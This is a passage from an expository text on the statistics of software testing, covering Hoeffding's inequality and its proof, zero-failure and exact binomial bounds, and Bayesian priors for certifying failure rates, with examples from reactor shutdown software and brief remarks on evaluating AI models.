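Even if we assume opposite verdicts, the theorem fails when the tester can choose each query based on earlier outputs. Suppose inputs and outputs are whole numbers, and a system f counts as aligned if f(f(0)) = 0. For any finite list of queries fixed in advance, there are an aligned and a misaligned system that agree on the whole list, because both can send 0 to the same number outside the list and differ only on that number. But a tester who runs the system on 0, and then on the output, gets the right verdict after two queries.

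A repaired version of the theorem holds. Suppose there is an aligned system such that, for every finite set of queries, some misaligned system gives the same answers to those queries. Then no procedure that learns about systems only through finitely many queries can be both sound and complete. This follows from the general proof about g, applied to alignment. The system with threshold 0.05 meets the condition, and so does a correct square-root routine when the black box might contain g. The condition is also plausible for a language model that must behave well on every prompt of any length, since no known general property of these models rules out a failure on a single prompt.

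Agarwal's experiment is weaker support for it. She trained a network with two inputs and 32 hidden units to keep its output at 0.5 or above on a square region. She then applied interval bound propagation, which uses the network's weights to calculate a guaranteed lower bound on its output over a region. It certified parts covering up to 49% of the square but was inconclusive for those covering 64% or more. For the full square, the lower bound was only 0.0002. Agarwal attributes the shortfall to the theorem about queries.

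However, that theorem doesn't apply to a method that reads the weights, and finitely many checks would settle this case. Each hidden unit bends the network's output along one straight line, and the output is linear between the lines. Its lowest value on the square is therefore at a corner, at a crossing of two lines, or where a line meets an edge. There are at most 564 such points, and running the network on all of them would show whether it falls below 0.5 anywhere on the square or the bounds were too loose.

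### Assumptions that tests cannot verify

All of these methods need knowledge about the function that black-box tests can't supply. If finitely many tests could show that a routine's discrepancy never changes faster than x, the tester could add the hundred tests that settle correctness under that assumption, and so prove correctness with finitely many tests and no assumptions. The construction of g shows that this is impossible. The same reasoning applies to any assumption that would make finitely many passes conclusive on an infinite domain, including a limit on a polynomial's degree. Budd and colleagues also rely on an assumption that the tests can't confirm when they treat a finite test set as conclusive for any program that is "not pathological".

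Tests can still expose a false assumption. Two nearby inputs with very different discrepancies are enough to refute the speed limit.

In *A Theory of Black-Box Tests*, Torabi Dashti and Basin show that even everyday testing depends on assumptions of this sort. If a program handles an empty list correctly once, most test engineers conclude that it always will. That follows only if the program is deterministic. Torabi Dashti and Basin would class determinism as a prohibition, because it forbids a second, different output for the same input. Tests can therefore refute determinism but never verify it.

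A test can verify some assumptions. For example, one run can verify that a system is able to return 0 for the input 1. Torabi Dashti and Basin show how a tester can use such a fact to refute certain requirements that tests could not otherwise refute. But this fact doesn't rule out other behavior by the system, so even with it, a finite set of passing tests doesn't prove that the system is correct on every input.

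The stronger assumptions have to come from somewhere else, such as an analysis of the source code. That analysis may be difficult for a program whose parts run at the same time, because the result can depend on the scheduler, the software that decides which part runs when. Testers often have no access to the scheduler or can treat it only as another black box. Torabi Dashti and Basin recommend that testers who can't justify determinism by other means report the untested assumption along with the test results.

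## What does Hoeffding's inequality say about a sampled failure rate?

If a tester knows a limit on a polynomial's degree, or on how fast a function changes, a few tests can amount to a proof. A tester who has only the black box usually knows neither limit. Random sampling doesn't require such knowledge, because its assumptions are about how the tester draws the inputs. But it gives only an upper limit on the failure rate, which is weaker than a proof.

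### The inequality

Score each test 1 if the judge rejects the output and 0 if the judge accepts it. With Z₁, Z₂, …, Zₙ for the scores of n tests, the observed failure rate is their average:

p̂ = (Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Zₙ)/n.

If the tester draws each input from a distribution under which the function fails with probability p, each score is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The expected value of a score, which is the average of its possible values weighted by their probabilities, is therefore p. This means p̂ equals p on average, but any single set of tests may give a value that is too high or too low.

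The statistician Wassily Hoeffding's theorem of 1963 limits how often it is far off. If the n tests are independent, then for any margin t above zero,

Pr(p − p̂ ≥ t) ≤ exp(−2nt²),

where exp(x) means eˣ and e is about 2.718. The same limit holds for the opposite error, in which p̂ is too high by t or more. Adding the two limits gives the two-sided version:

Pr(|p̂ − p| ≥ t) ≤ 2exp(−2nt²).

A tester who worries only that luck has made a routine look better than it is needs only the one-sided version of the inequality. With 10,000 tests, the chance that the observed failure rate is at least two percentage points below the true rate is at most exp(−8), or about 1 in 3,000. With 20,000 tests, it is at most exp(−16), or about 1 in 9 million.

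Abu-Mostafa's Caltech lecture slides explain Hoeffding's inequality with a bin of red and green marbles. A mostly red bin can yield a mostly green sample, so a sample can't prove what mix the bin holds. But the share of red in a large sample is probably close to the share in the bin. The inequality gives a lower bound on that probability for every sample size.

### The proof

For each test, let D = p − Z, the expected score minus the actual score. D equals p when the test passes and p − 1 when it fails, and its expected value is zero. Let S be the sum of the n values of D. Then S = n(p − p̂), so S ≥ nt exactly when the observed rate is at least t below p.

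The proof starts from Markov's inequality, which applies to any quantity Y that is never negative:

Pr(Y ≥ c) ≤ E[Y]/c for any c above zero,

where E[Y] is the expected value of Y. If a tenth of the households in a town own at least a million dollars each and nobody is in debt, the average household owns at least $100,000. Markov's inequality is the same observation turned round.

Markov's inequality is too weak on its own. Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, applies it directly to an observed average, and the resulting bound stays the same however many observations there are. Squaring the deviation before applying Markov's inequality gives Chebyshev's inequality, whose bound here, p(1 − p)/(nt²), shrinks slowly as n grows. Guaranteeing that the chance of a one percentage point error is at most 1 in 1,000, whatever p is, takes 2.5 million tests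 with Chebyshev's inequality and 34,539 with Hoeffding's.

The improvement comes from using an exponential instead of a square. Choose any number s above zero and let Y be exp(sS). This is always positive, and it rises with S, so S ≥ nt exactly when exp(sS) ≥ exp(snt). Markov's inequality then gives

Pr(S ≥ nt) ≤ E[exp(sS)]/exp(snt).

Since S is a sum, exp(sS) is a product with one factor, exp(sD), for each test. For independent quantities, the expected value of a product is the product of the expected values. All the tests come from the same distribution, so

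E[exp(sS)] = (E[exp(sD)])ⁿ.

Seldin stresses that the proof fails here if the tests are not independent, and that the conclusion can also be false. For example, a tester who draws one input and runs a deterministic routine on it 10,000 times will observe a failure rate of 0 or 1, whatever p is.

The next step, Hoeffding's lemma, limits the size of each factor:

E[exp(sD)] ≤ exp(s²/8).

This is the only step that needs calculus. D is p with probability 1 − p and p − 1 with probability p. Writing L(s) for the natural logarithm of the left-hand side, we get

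L(s) = ln((1 − p)eˢᵖ + p eˢ⁽ᵖ⁻¹⁾) = sp + ln(1 − p + p e⁻ˢ).

At s = 0 this is zero. Its slope is p − w, where

w = p e⁻ˢ/(1 − p + p e⁻ˢ).

When s = 0, w equals p, so the slope is also zero. Differentiating again gives the slope's rate of increase, w(1 − w), which is at most 1/4 because w(1 − w) = 1/4 − (w − 1/2)².

So L(s) is like the distance covered by a car that starts from rest and never accelerates at more than 1/4. After time s, the car's speed is at most s/4, and it has gone at most s²/8. Hence L(s) ≤ s²/8, which proves the lemma.

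Putting the pieces together,

Pr(S ≥ nt) ≤ exp(n(s²/8 − st)).

This holds for every positive s, so we can pick the one that gives the lowest limit. Completing the square,

s²/8 − st = (s − 4t)²/8 − 2t².

The right-hand side is smallest at s = 4t, where it equals −2t². This gives the bound exp(−2nt²), as the theorem states. Replacing D with −D throughout proves the same bound for an observed rate that is too high.

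Computers have also checked the result. *Markov kernels in Mathlib's probability library* (2025) describes a version in Mathlib, the shared library of proofs in the language Lean, and *Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity* (2025) gives a Lean proof that uses Hoeffding's lemma.

For scores of 0 and 1, the inequality also follows from a bound that Herman Chernoff published in 1952. *A survey of Chernoff and Hoeffding bounds* (Gerbessiotis, 2025) gives this overlap as the reason people often use the two names for the same formula. Hoeffding's theorem also covers a judge who gives partial marks between 0 and 1. An exponential curve bends upwards, so between 0 and 1 it lies below the straight line joining its ends. A partial mark therefore contributes no more to the expected value than an all-or-nothing score with the same average would, and the limit exp(−2nt²)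 still holds, but for the average mark instead of the failure rate.

### Why the size of the domain does not matter

The proof does not use the number of possible inputs, so the domain may contain a hundred or uncountably many. Each test enters the calculation only through its score, and the function affects the scores only through p, the probability of its failure set.

The failure set's shape doesn't matter either, because one interval and ten thousand slivers with the same total width give the same p under uniform sampling. A tester couldn't tell the two cases apart from any number of scores, but doesn't need to if they want only p.

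Abu-Mostafa likewise contrasts the bin, where the unknown is a number, with machine learning, where it is an entire function. To connect them, he treats each input as a marble and colours it according to whether a given function gets it right. For a function fixed before sampling, the error rate in the sample is an estimate of how often the function is wrong. He calls this verification and distinguishes it from learning, which requires finding a good function among many.

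This is consistent with the proof that no finite set of tests can confirm that a function is correct everywhere. Under uniform sampling on [0,1], the faulty routine g and a correct one both have a failure rate of zero, so any upper bound on the failure rate holds for both.

On a finite domain, finding a single failure can take far more queries than estimating the failure rate. If one prompt in 4,096 leaks, finding it with 95% probability takes 3,892 queries, and that number grows in proportion to the domain. With 600 random draws, we can say with 95% confidence that the true share of leaking prompts is at most five percentage points above the share in the sample, whether there are 4,096 prompts or 10⁴⁷⁰. But those 600 draws can't rule out a single leaking prompt among 4,096, because that is a share of only about 0.02%.

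A small domain can still help, because a tester who draws every item on a finite list learns the exact failure rate. Hoeffding showed that the same limit applies to draws from a finite list without repeats, even though such draws are not independent. Seldin explains why this is plausible. If the early draws contain too many failures, the remaining items contain too few, which pulls the average back.

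### From the inequality to a test procedure

To keep the chance of error at or below δ, the tester needs exp(−2nt²) ≤ δ. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the number of tests:

n ≥ ln(1/δ)/(2t²).

The procedure is then as follows.

1. Fix the function, the judge, the test distribution, the margin t and the chance of error δ.
2. Calculate n from the formula and round up.
3. Draw n inputs independently from the test distribution, run the function on each, and let the judge mark every output.
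4. Count the failures, k, and report k/n + t as the upper bound on the failure rate, with confidence 1 − δ.

The bound is false only if the observed rate is more than t below the true rate, and the choice of n limits the probability of that to at most δ.

The table gives the number of tests for a one-sided bound.

| Margin t | 95% confidence | 99% confidence | 99.9% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
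| 0.1 | 150 | 231 | 346 |
| 0.01 | 14,979 | 23,026 | 34,539 |
| 0.001 | 1,497,867 | 2,302,586 | 3,453,878 |

The formula divides by the square of the margin, so a margin ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many tests. This is because chance errors in independent tests partly cancel, so their total typically grows in proportion to √n. The average is the total divided by n, so its error shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n.

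Raising the confidence level takes relatively few extra tests, because the number required grows with the logarithm of 1/δ. Going from 95% to 99.9% confidence cuts δ, the permitted chance of error, fiftyfold but multiplies the number of tests by only about 2.3. At a margin of 0.01, every additional 11,513 tests reduce δ by a factor of ten.

How long the tests take depends mostly on who or what judges the outputs. An automatic check that handles a thousand square roots a second would finish the 1.5 million tests in 25 minutes. A person who spends a minute on each output would need about 250 hours for the 14,979 tests and nearly three years of nonstop work for the 1.5 million.

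*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) uses Hoeffding's inequality to calculate how many samples are enough to estimate an AI model's risk in deployment with a probe that reads the model's internals. The number again grows with the inverse square of the permitted error, so halving the error quadruples the number of samples.

Estimating p to within t in both directions requires replacing ln(1/δ) with ln(2/δ). For a margin of 0.01 and 95% confidence, this raises the number of tests from 14,979 to 18,445. *Guaranteed Monte Carlo Methods for Bernoulli Random Variables* (2014) applies the inequality to this kind of problem, where the user chooses in advance the width of the interval around an unknown probability.

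### Twelve failures in 10,000 tests

Often the budget fixes the number of tests, and the tester has to accept whatever margin it buys. Rearranging the same formula gives

t = √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

Suppose a tester can afford 10,000 tests and wants 95% confidence. Then δ is 0.05, ln(1/δ) is about 2.996, and t is √(2.996/20,000), or about 0.0122. If 12 of the tests fail, the observed rate is 0.0012, and the upper bound is

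0.0012 + 0.0122 = 0.0134, or about 1.34%.

The margin makes up nearly all of this bound. Another 10,000 tests of the same routine might produce 9 or 15 failures, giving a bound of 1.31% or 1.37%. Even with no failures, the bound would be 1.22%, because the margin depends only on n and δ.

For the square-root routine with the hidden interval, a margin of 0.0122 is more than a hundred times the true failure rate of 0.0001. A margin of 0.001 is more useful, but it requires 1,497,867 tests at 95% confidence. On average, about 150 of those inputs would fall inside the hidden interval. The tester would report an upper bound of about 0.0011, eleven times the true rate, and could also show the programmer the failing inputs.

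### What the certificate asserts

After the 12 failures, the tester can certify with 95% confidence that the probability that this judge rejects this routine's output on an input drawn from this distribution is at most 1.34%. This guarantee applies only to that routine, judge and distribution.

As with the zero-failure test, the 95% probability refers to the random draw of the tests. In *Hoeffding's Inequality*, Scott and Zimmer (2014) single this out as the key point. Seldin warns that it is easy to miss when the bound is written in the usual way, p ≤ p̂ + t, because p then looks like the random quantity.

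Suppose the routine's true failure rate is 2%. In 10,000 tests, the average number of failures would be 200, and the tester issues a false certificate only if there are 77 or fewer. Hoeffding's inequality guarantees that the chance of this is at most 5%.

The upper bound on p is 1.34%, but the observed rate of 0.12% remains the natural estimate of p. The certificate also counts an answer that is wrong by 0.1 the same as one that is wrong by a million, unless the judge gives partial marks for small errors. It doesn't show where in the domain the failures are.

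### Enough tests, but perhaps more than necessary

The formula for n gives a number of tests that is always enough, though a smaller number would usually do. For the routine that fails 2% of the time, the true chance of seeing 77 failures or fewer is below 1 in 10²¹, while the inequality guarantees only that it is at most 1 in 20.

Most of this slack comes from one step in the proof, which replaces w(1 − w) with its largest possible value, 1/4. When s is zero, w(1 − w) equals p(1 − p), the variance of a single score, which measures how much the scores vary from test to test. If p is one half, the variance is 1/4 and the replacement loosens the limit very little. If p is 0.0001, the variance is about 0.0001, and the proof uses a value about 2,500 times too large. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2023) says the inequality gives up tightness for generality, since a small variance ought to give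 a tighter limit but does not appear in the formula.

As Scott and Zimmer point out, bounds that include the variance can be tighter, but here the variance depends on p, which the tester is trying to find. Hoeffding's formula needs only n, t and δ, so the tester can calculate it before running any tests. Other methods, including the exact binomial bound, also work without knowing the variance in advance, and they give much lower limits when failures are rare.

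Some slack remains even when p is one half, where the scores vary most. For a one-sided margin of 0.01 at 95% confidence, the usual bell-curve approximation suggests that about 6,800 tests would then be enough, less than half of the 14,979 that Hoeffding's formula requires. Mathematicians took a long time to remove this kind of slack in general. Bentkus (2004) writes in *On Hoeffding's inequalities* that nobody improved on the inequalities until 1995, when Michel Talagrand supplied factors missing from two of them.

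## What can be claimed when every test passes?

After 10,000 tests without a failure, Hoeffding's inequality gives an upper bound of 1.22% on the failure rate, at 95% confidence. But a routine that failed 1.22% of the time would average 122 failures in 10,000 tests, and its chance of having none is below 1 in 10⁵³. A tester can get a much tighter bound by calculating the chance of no failures directly.

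### The zero-failure bound

A function with failure rate p passes n independent tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance shrinks as p grows. The tester finds the failure rate u at which it has fallen to δ:

(1 − u)ⁿ = δ, which gives u = 1 − δ^(1/n).

If all n tests pass, the tester certifies that the failure rate is at most u. A function with a higher failure rate passes them all with probability below δ, so the confidence is at least 1 − δ.

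For 95% confidence, δ = 0.05 and ln δ ≈ −3, so for large n the bound is very close to 3/n. This approximation is called the rule of three. It is slightly conservative, partly because the exact numerator is nearer 2.996. After 30 passing tests, it gives 10%, while the exact figure is 9.5%. The numerator rises to about 4.6 for 99% confidence and 6.9 for 99.9%.

The rule became well known in medicine through a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand, "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?" Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues urge surgeons to remember it when they read about a zero complication rate, or when a procedure has not yet gone disastrously wrong for them (*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, 1995). A surgeon who has done 50 operations without a death can say with 95% confidence only that the death rate is below about 6%. The same arithmetic applies to an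 AI model that answers every benchmark question correctly, provided the questions are independent draws.

The square-root routine with the hidden interval has a real failure rate of 0.01%. It passes 10,000 tests 37% of the time, and the tester then correctly certifies a failure rate of at most 0.03%. It passes 30,000 tests just under 5% of the time, and the tester then wrongly certifies a failure rate very slightly below 0.01%. The certificate's 5% chance of error allows for such cases.

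### Why Hoeffding's bound is so much higher

The table compares the two bounds after a clean run, both at 95% confidence.

| Clean tests | Zero-failure bound | Hoeffding's bound |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95% | 12.2% |
| 1,000 | 0.299% | 3.87% |
| 10,000 | 0.0300% | 1.22% |
| 100,000 | 0.00300% | 0.387% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000300% | 0.122% |

Running 100 times as many tests divides the zero-failure bound by 100 but Hoeffding's bound by only 10. To certify a failure rate of at most one in 1,000, a tester needs 2,995 passing tests with the zero-failure bound and 1,497,867 with Hoeffding's.

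With the smaller number of tests, a routine that meets the limit can still be denied a certificate. A routine that fails once in 2,000 runs on average has half the failure rate the limit allows, but it has a 78% chance of failing at least one of the 2,995 tests, and a single failure is enough to deny the certificate.

The factor of 500 comes from comparing two exponents. If the failure rate is p and no test fails, the observed rate is too low by p, so t equals p and Hoeffding's bound on the probability of this is exp(−2np²). The true probability is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to exp(−np) when p is small. When p is 0.001, the true exponent is about −0.001n and Hoeffding's is −0.000002n, a ratio of about 500.

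The loss comes from Hoeffding's lemma, which bounds the second derivative of L(s) by 1/4. When p is 0.001, the second derivative is only about 0.001 at s = 0, and it falls as s grows because w shrinks.

Hoeffding knew this, and his 1963 paper contains sharper limits, which Gerbessiotis sets out. One uses the actual variance and, for failure rates up to one half, equals exp(−nt²/(2p(1 − p))). It lets a tester certify a failure rate of at most one in 1,000 with 5,986 clean tests instead of 1.5 million. The remaining factor of two arises because the acceleration keeps falling, which the sharpest of Hoeffding's limits takes into account.

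To derive the sharpest limit, we keep L(s) as it stands. Let a be an observed failure rate below p, so that the margin t is p − a. Before Hoeffding's lemma comes in, the proof gives a limit of exp(n(L(s) − st)). Since L(s) = sp + ln(1 − p + p e⁻ˢ), the exponent is

n(sa + ln(1 − p + p e⁻ˢ)).

This is smallest at the value of s that makes w equal to a. Substituting that value gives

Pr(p̂ ≤ a) ≤ exp(−nD), where D = a ln(a/p) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − p)).

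D is the relative entropy, also called the Kullback-Leibler divergence. It measures how far apart the failure rates a and p are, and is zero only when they are equal. If no test fails, a is zero and the first term of D disappears, leaving −ln(1 − p). The relative-entropy bound then becomes (1 − p)ⁿ, which is the exact probability that all n tests pass.

### When a few tests fail

A tester who sees some failures can still use the exact binomial bound, which Clopper and Pearson published in 1934, instead of Hoeffding's formula. After k failures in n tests, the upper bound is the failure rate at which the probability of k or fewer failures is exactly δ. Higher rates make so few failures less likely than δ. For k = 0 this is the zero-failure bound.

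The bound is false only when the tester sees so few failures that, at the true failure rate, the probability of seeing that many or fewer is below δ. Together, all such failure counts have probability below δ, so the confidence is at least 1 − δ.

Hoeffding's formula gave a bound of 1.34% for the routine that failed 12 of 10,000 tests. The relative-entropy form gives about 0.23%, and the exact binomial bound is about 0.19%. The observed failure rate was 0.12%, so Hoeffding's formula adds 1.22 percentage points and the exact bound adds 0.07.

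The relative-entropy form has some slack here because it is derived from Markov's inequality, while the exact bound sums the binomial probabilities. *Tight Bounds on the Binomial CDF, and the Minimum of i.i.d Binomials* (Zhu, Ohannessian and Srebro, 2025) bounds these probabilities both below and above in terms of relative entropy, which shows how large the slack can be.

"Exact" describes how the bound is calculated. The actual chance that the bound is false is usually somewhat below δ, because the number of failures must be a whole number. For example, with 10,000 tests of the square-root routine at 95% confidence, the lowest bound the tester can report is 0.03%. The routine's true failure rate is 0.01%, so the bound is never false for this routine.

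If the judge only marks outputs right or wrong, a tester with a computer has little reason to prefer any of Hoeffding's formulas to the exact binomial bound. When the judge gives partial marks, the binomial distribution no longer applies, but Hoeffding's formulas, including the relative-entropy form, are still valid.

### 4,603 demands on a reactor's shutdown system

Certifying a failure rate of at most one in 1,000 at 99% confidence takes at least 4,603 tests without a failure, a figure reliability engineers often quote as about 4,600. Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, describe a use of such a test. A utility company wanted to show that the software meant to shut down its nuclear reactor in an emergency would fail at most once in 1,000 demands. A demand is a set of sensor readings that calls for a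 shutdown. The company had a simulator that could produce realistic demands, and the plan was to run 5,000 of them without a failure.

One in 1,000 is a modest target for a nuclear reactor, but it was acceptable because the plant had other protection, including a simpler backup system that did not use software.

If one demand failed, the tester could still support the same claim statistically by running 6,636 demands in total with no other failure. But a regulator will not license a reactor whose shutdown software has a known fault, so the supplier has to repair the fault and the tester has to test the software again.

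Littlewood and Wright show that treating the repaired software as new and requiring it to pass all 4,603 demands can be too lenient, because this ignores the failure in the earlier test. Even unrepaired software will eventually pass if the test is repeated enough times. A system that fails once in 1,000 demands on average has a 1% chance of passing on each attempt, so it needs about 100 attempts on average.

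One proposed Bayesian rule counts every demand and every failure so far. Software that fails on its 1,000th demand must pass about 5,600 more, while software that fails near the end of the first test needs only about 2,000 more. The rule doesn't assume that the repair made the software more reliable, but it also ignores the possibility that the repair introduced a worse fault.

### From confidence to probability

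The tester needs a prior to turn 99% confidence into a probability that the software meets its target. A common choice is the uniform prior, under which every failure rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely before testing.

A clean run of n demands multiplies the weight on each failure rate p by (1 − p)ⁿ, the chance that a routine with that rate would pass them all. Once the weights are rescaled to add up to one, the probability that the failure rate is above u is (1 − u)ⁿ⁺¹, which is the zero-failure formula with one extra test. The Bayesian tester can therefore claim 99% probability after 4,602 clean demands, one fewer than the 4,603 needed for 99% confidence.

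The numbers are almost the same, but the Bayesian claim is about the software itself, which Littlewood and Wright find more natural. However, the claim is only as reliable as the prior, and the uniform prior is odd for software because it assigns 99.9% probability, before any testing, to a failure rate above one in 1,000.

A Bayesian tester can also predict future tests. Under the uniform prior, the chance that the next m tests all pass after n clean ones is

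(n + 1)/(n + m + 1).

After 10,000 clean tests, the next test fails with probability 1 in 10,002. The chance of another 10,000 clean tests is just over one half.

*Estimating the probability of failure when testing reveals no failures* (Miller, Morell and colleagues, 1992) introduced formulas for estimating the probability that software will fail after it has passed every test. The formulas combine the test results with a prior for the failure rate and information about the distribution of inputs, so the tester can revise the estimate if the expected use changes. Miller and colleagues recommend this kind of analysis especially for reusable software.

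Suppose the square-root routine passes 10,000 uniform tests and a new program calls it only with numbers below 0.01. Only about 100 of the tests were in that range. If the tester applies the uniform prior to the failure rate in that range alone, the estimated chance of failure on the next call is about 1 in 102 instead of 1 in 10,002.

A tester who knows more can use a different prior. Littlewood and Wright use the beta family, whose two adjustable numbers, a and b, work roughly like a failures and b passes from earlier experience. After n clean tests, the estimated failure rate is a/(a + b + n). The uniform prior has a = b = 1. A tester who expects a failure rate of one in 10,000 might choose a = 1 and b = 9,999. A thousand clean tests would then lower the estimate only from one in 10,000 to one in 11,000. The choice of a and b can matter more than the tests, and *Quantifying parameters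 for Bayesian prior assumptions when estimating the probability of failure* addresses that choice for the model of Miller and colleagues.

### An even chance of lasting as long again

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, ask what a long period without failure says about a system that runs continuously. They assume that failures arrive at random at a constant rate of λ per hour, so the chance of none in t hours is exp(−λt). They represent ignorance by giving every positive value of λ the same weight. After t₀ hours without a failure, averaging over the possible values of λ gives

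Pr(no failure in the next t hours) = t₀/(t₀ + t).

An observer who starts from ignorance and sees a system run for t₀ hours without failing should give it an even chance of running for another t₀ hours without failing. If t₀ is 1,000, the chance that it lasts another million hours is about one in 1,000. For an even chance of a billion failure-free hours, the observer would first have to watch it run for a billion hours without failing, which is too long for testing alone to show that a system is ultra-reliable.

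Littlewood and Strigini admit that this prior is "rather unrealistic". They first considered a prior that gives the observer's earlier beliefs as little influence as possible. It works well when there are some failures, but when there are none, it puts infinite weight on failure rates near zero. The total then cannot be rescaled to one, so the observer cannot make any prediction.

Other priors meant to express ignorance give different answers. The Jeffreys prior, a beta prior with a = b = 1/2, gives more weight to very low and very high failure rates than a uniform prior does. After 10,000 clean tests, it halves the estimated chance that the next test fails, to 1 in 20,002, and raises the chance of another 10,000 clean tests from about 50% to about 71%. Littlewood and Strigini reply that such differences are too small to matter when the required reliability is several orders of magnitude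 beyond what tests can show. That is right for their systems, but when a target is near the limit of what the tests can support, a factor of two may decide whether a product passes.

*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* uses this conflict to argue for priors based on what people know. It also warns that choosing a high estimate for safety can cause problems in later calculations. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* similarly objects that the rule of three gives pessimistic estimates, and that the pessimism builds up when people combine several probabilities.

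Suppose a device has ten parts, any of which can make it fail, and each part has passed 10,000 tests of its own. If the ten failure rates add up to r, the chance that all 100,000 tests pass is at most exp(−10,000r), which is below 5% when r exceeds 0.03%. The tester can therefore certify, with 95% confidence, that the ten rates add up to at most 0.03%. Applying the rule of three to each part and adding the ten bounds would give 0.3%, which is ten times as high.

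A strong prior can lead to a strong conclusion, but most of that conclusion comes from the prior. Littlewood and Strigini consider an observer who needs a 50% chance that a system will run for a million hours but can test it for only 1,000. In one of their examples, the observer reaches 50% after a test without failures only by starting at 45.8%. In another, the observer starts at 49.9%.

### The possibility that the software is perfect

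All of these priors assign zero probability to a failure rate of exactly zero. The chance of passing m more tests therefore falls towards zero as m grows, however many tests the software has already passed. Someone who thinks a simple program may contain no faults would not accept this.

In *Conservative Claims about the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2015) call a system perfect if it will never fail in a particular operating environment. This is weaker than being correct on every input, since inputs that never come up in that environment don't count.

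The idea is attractive for systems with long lives. Zhao and colleagues point out that an operator needs a failure rate of about one in 10,000 to be 99% sure that a system will survive 100 demands, and about one in a million for 10,000 demands. But an operator who is 99% sure that the system is perfect is at least 99% sure that it will survive any number of demands.

Passing every test can raise the probability that a system is perfect if imperfect systems fail often enough to be caught. Suppose there are 500 perfect square-root routines and 500 faulty ones with the hidden interval of width 0.0001. After 10,000 tests of each routine, all the perfect ones and about 184 of the faulty ones have passed every test, so a routine picked at random from these has a 73% chance of being perfect. After 30,000 tests, only about 25 faulty ones remain and the chance is 95%. But if the faulty routines failed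 only once in a billion runs, all 500 would almost certainly pass 30,000 tests each.

The answer therefore depends on how often the software would fail if it were imperfect, which an assessor is unlikely to know in any detail. Zhao and colleagues ask the assessor to judge only two probabilities: that the software is perfect, and that it is imperfect but fails less often than some limit. They then look for the most pessimistic prior that fits both.

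Suppose the answers are 50% and 40%. In the worst case, the whole 40% belongs to failure rates so small that the tests have almost no chance of revealing them. Clean tests can then eliminate only the remaining 10%, so the assessor can never guarantee a probability of perfection above 50/90, or about 56%. Zhao and colleagues consider such results too conservative to be of much practical use. They then exclude priors that a reasonable assessor would reject and get more useful numbers, though they don't claim these are realistic.

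A belief in perfection helps more if the assessor only wants to know the chance that the system fails on the next demand. *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) considers an expert who is 99% sure that a system fails at most five times in 10,000 demands. The table gives the highest chance of failure on the next demand consistent with this belief, in failures per million demands. The columns differ in how much of the 99% the expert assigns to perfection.

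| Clean demands | No belief in perfection | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,495 | 10,445 | 10,245 | 10,045 |
| 100 | 537 | 484 | 278 | 80 |
| 1,000 | 504 | 423 | 189 | 32 |

Before any tests, the expert's 1% of doubt accounts for nearly the whole figure, because in the worst case it means a system that always fails. A hundred demands without a failure remove most of that contribution. After that, the figure barely falls if the expert has no belief that the system is perfect. The other 99% of the expert's belief might all sit at exactly five failures in 10,000, so the figure can never fall below 500 per million. If the expert is 90% confident that the system is perfect, the figure falls to 32 per million.

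After 1,000 clean demands, two experts who agree about the 99% and have seen the same tests can differ by a factor of 13, solely because of their prior beliefs about perfection. This is why such priors are controversial. Bishop and colleagues defend them by arguing that an expert can give reasons for believing in perfection, such as a very simple design and a formal proof of correctness. They think real experts would find this easier than judging that a complex system has faults but almost never fails.

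In a 2011 review of their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini agree that good engineering practice is evidence that software is free of faults, not that its failure rate is below any particular number. But they report that some practitioners they respect refuse to assign probabilities to design faults at all, because they think doing so tempts people to delude themselves.

The defence is reasonable, but it shows only that a belief in perfection can have a basis. Choosing between a probability of perfection of 10% and one of 90% would take a record of how often similar software turned out to be perfect, and a few past successes are weak evidence. In their 1993 paper, Littlewood and Strigini apply the formula for the uniform prior to development methods. If a method has produced ten successful systems out of ten, the probability that the next one falls short is still 1 in 12, or about 8%.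 Formal proofs might justify a stronger prior, but in 2011 Littlewood and Strigini complained that nobody was collecting data on how often a "proved" property turned out to be false.

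## How many tests does a small failure rate take, and can the number be cut?

The zero-failure formula removes nearly all the slack in Hoeffding's inequality, so 2,995 tests without a failure are enough to certify a failure rate of at most one in 1,000 at 95% confidence. No calculation can reduce this number much further, because a much smaller set of test results would not contain enough information to support the same claim.

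### A limit that binds every test

Suppose a tester has a method that uses n independent draws and always certifies a perfect function as failing less often than p. Now give the tester a function that fails with probability exactly p. With probability (1 − p)ⁿ, no draw lands in the failure set. The tester then sees what a perfect function would have shown, and so issues the same certificate, which is now false. To keep the chance of error at or below δ, the method needs

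(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ δ, or n ≥ ln(1/δ)/(−ln(1 − p)).

When p is small, −ln(1 − p) is almost equal to p, so the limit is about ln(1/δ)/p. At 95% confidence that is 3/p. The proof makes no assumption about how the tester analyses the results, so no sharper inequality can get round it. (A Bayesian tester may reach a conclusion sooner, but only with a prior that already favours it.)

A tester who chooses the inputs instead of drawing them at random faces the same limit, unless they know something about the failure set. Suppose we divide [0,1] into a billion slivers of equal width and make the routine wrong throughout each sliver with probability p, independently of the others. The bad slivers have a total width very close to p. Until a test fails, the tester makes the same queries as on a perfect routine, and each sliver they reach is good with probability 1 − p. So all n tests pass with probability at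 least (1 − p)ⁿ, averaged over the possible arrangements of bad slivers, and for at least one arrangement the tester misses the failures with at least that probability.

Knowing the shape of the failure set helps. If the tester knows the set is a single interval at least 0.0001 wide, the grid of 10,001 points is certain to find it. Finding it with 95% probability takes 29,956 independent random tests.

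The table gives the number of clean tests needed to certify a failure rate of at most p. Bernot, Bouaziz and Le Gall use the same rule in *A Theory of Probabilistic Functional Testing* (1997) to tell a software vendor how many tests to generate before approving a product.

| Failure rate p | 95% confidence | 99% confidence | 99.9% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 44 | 66 |
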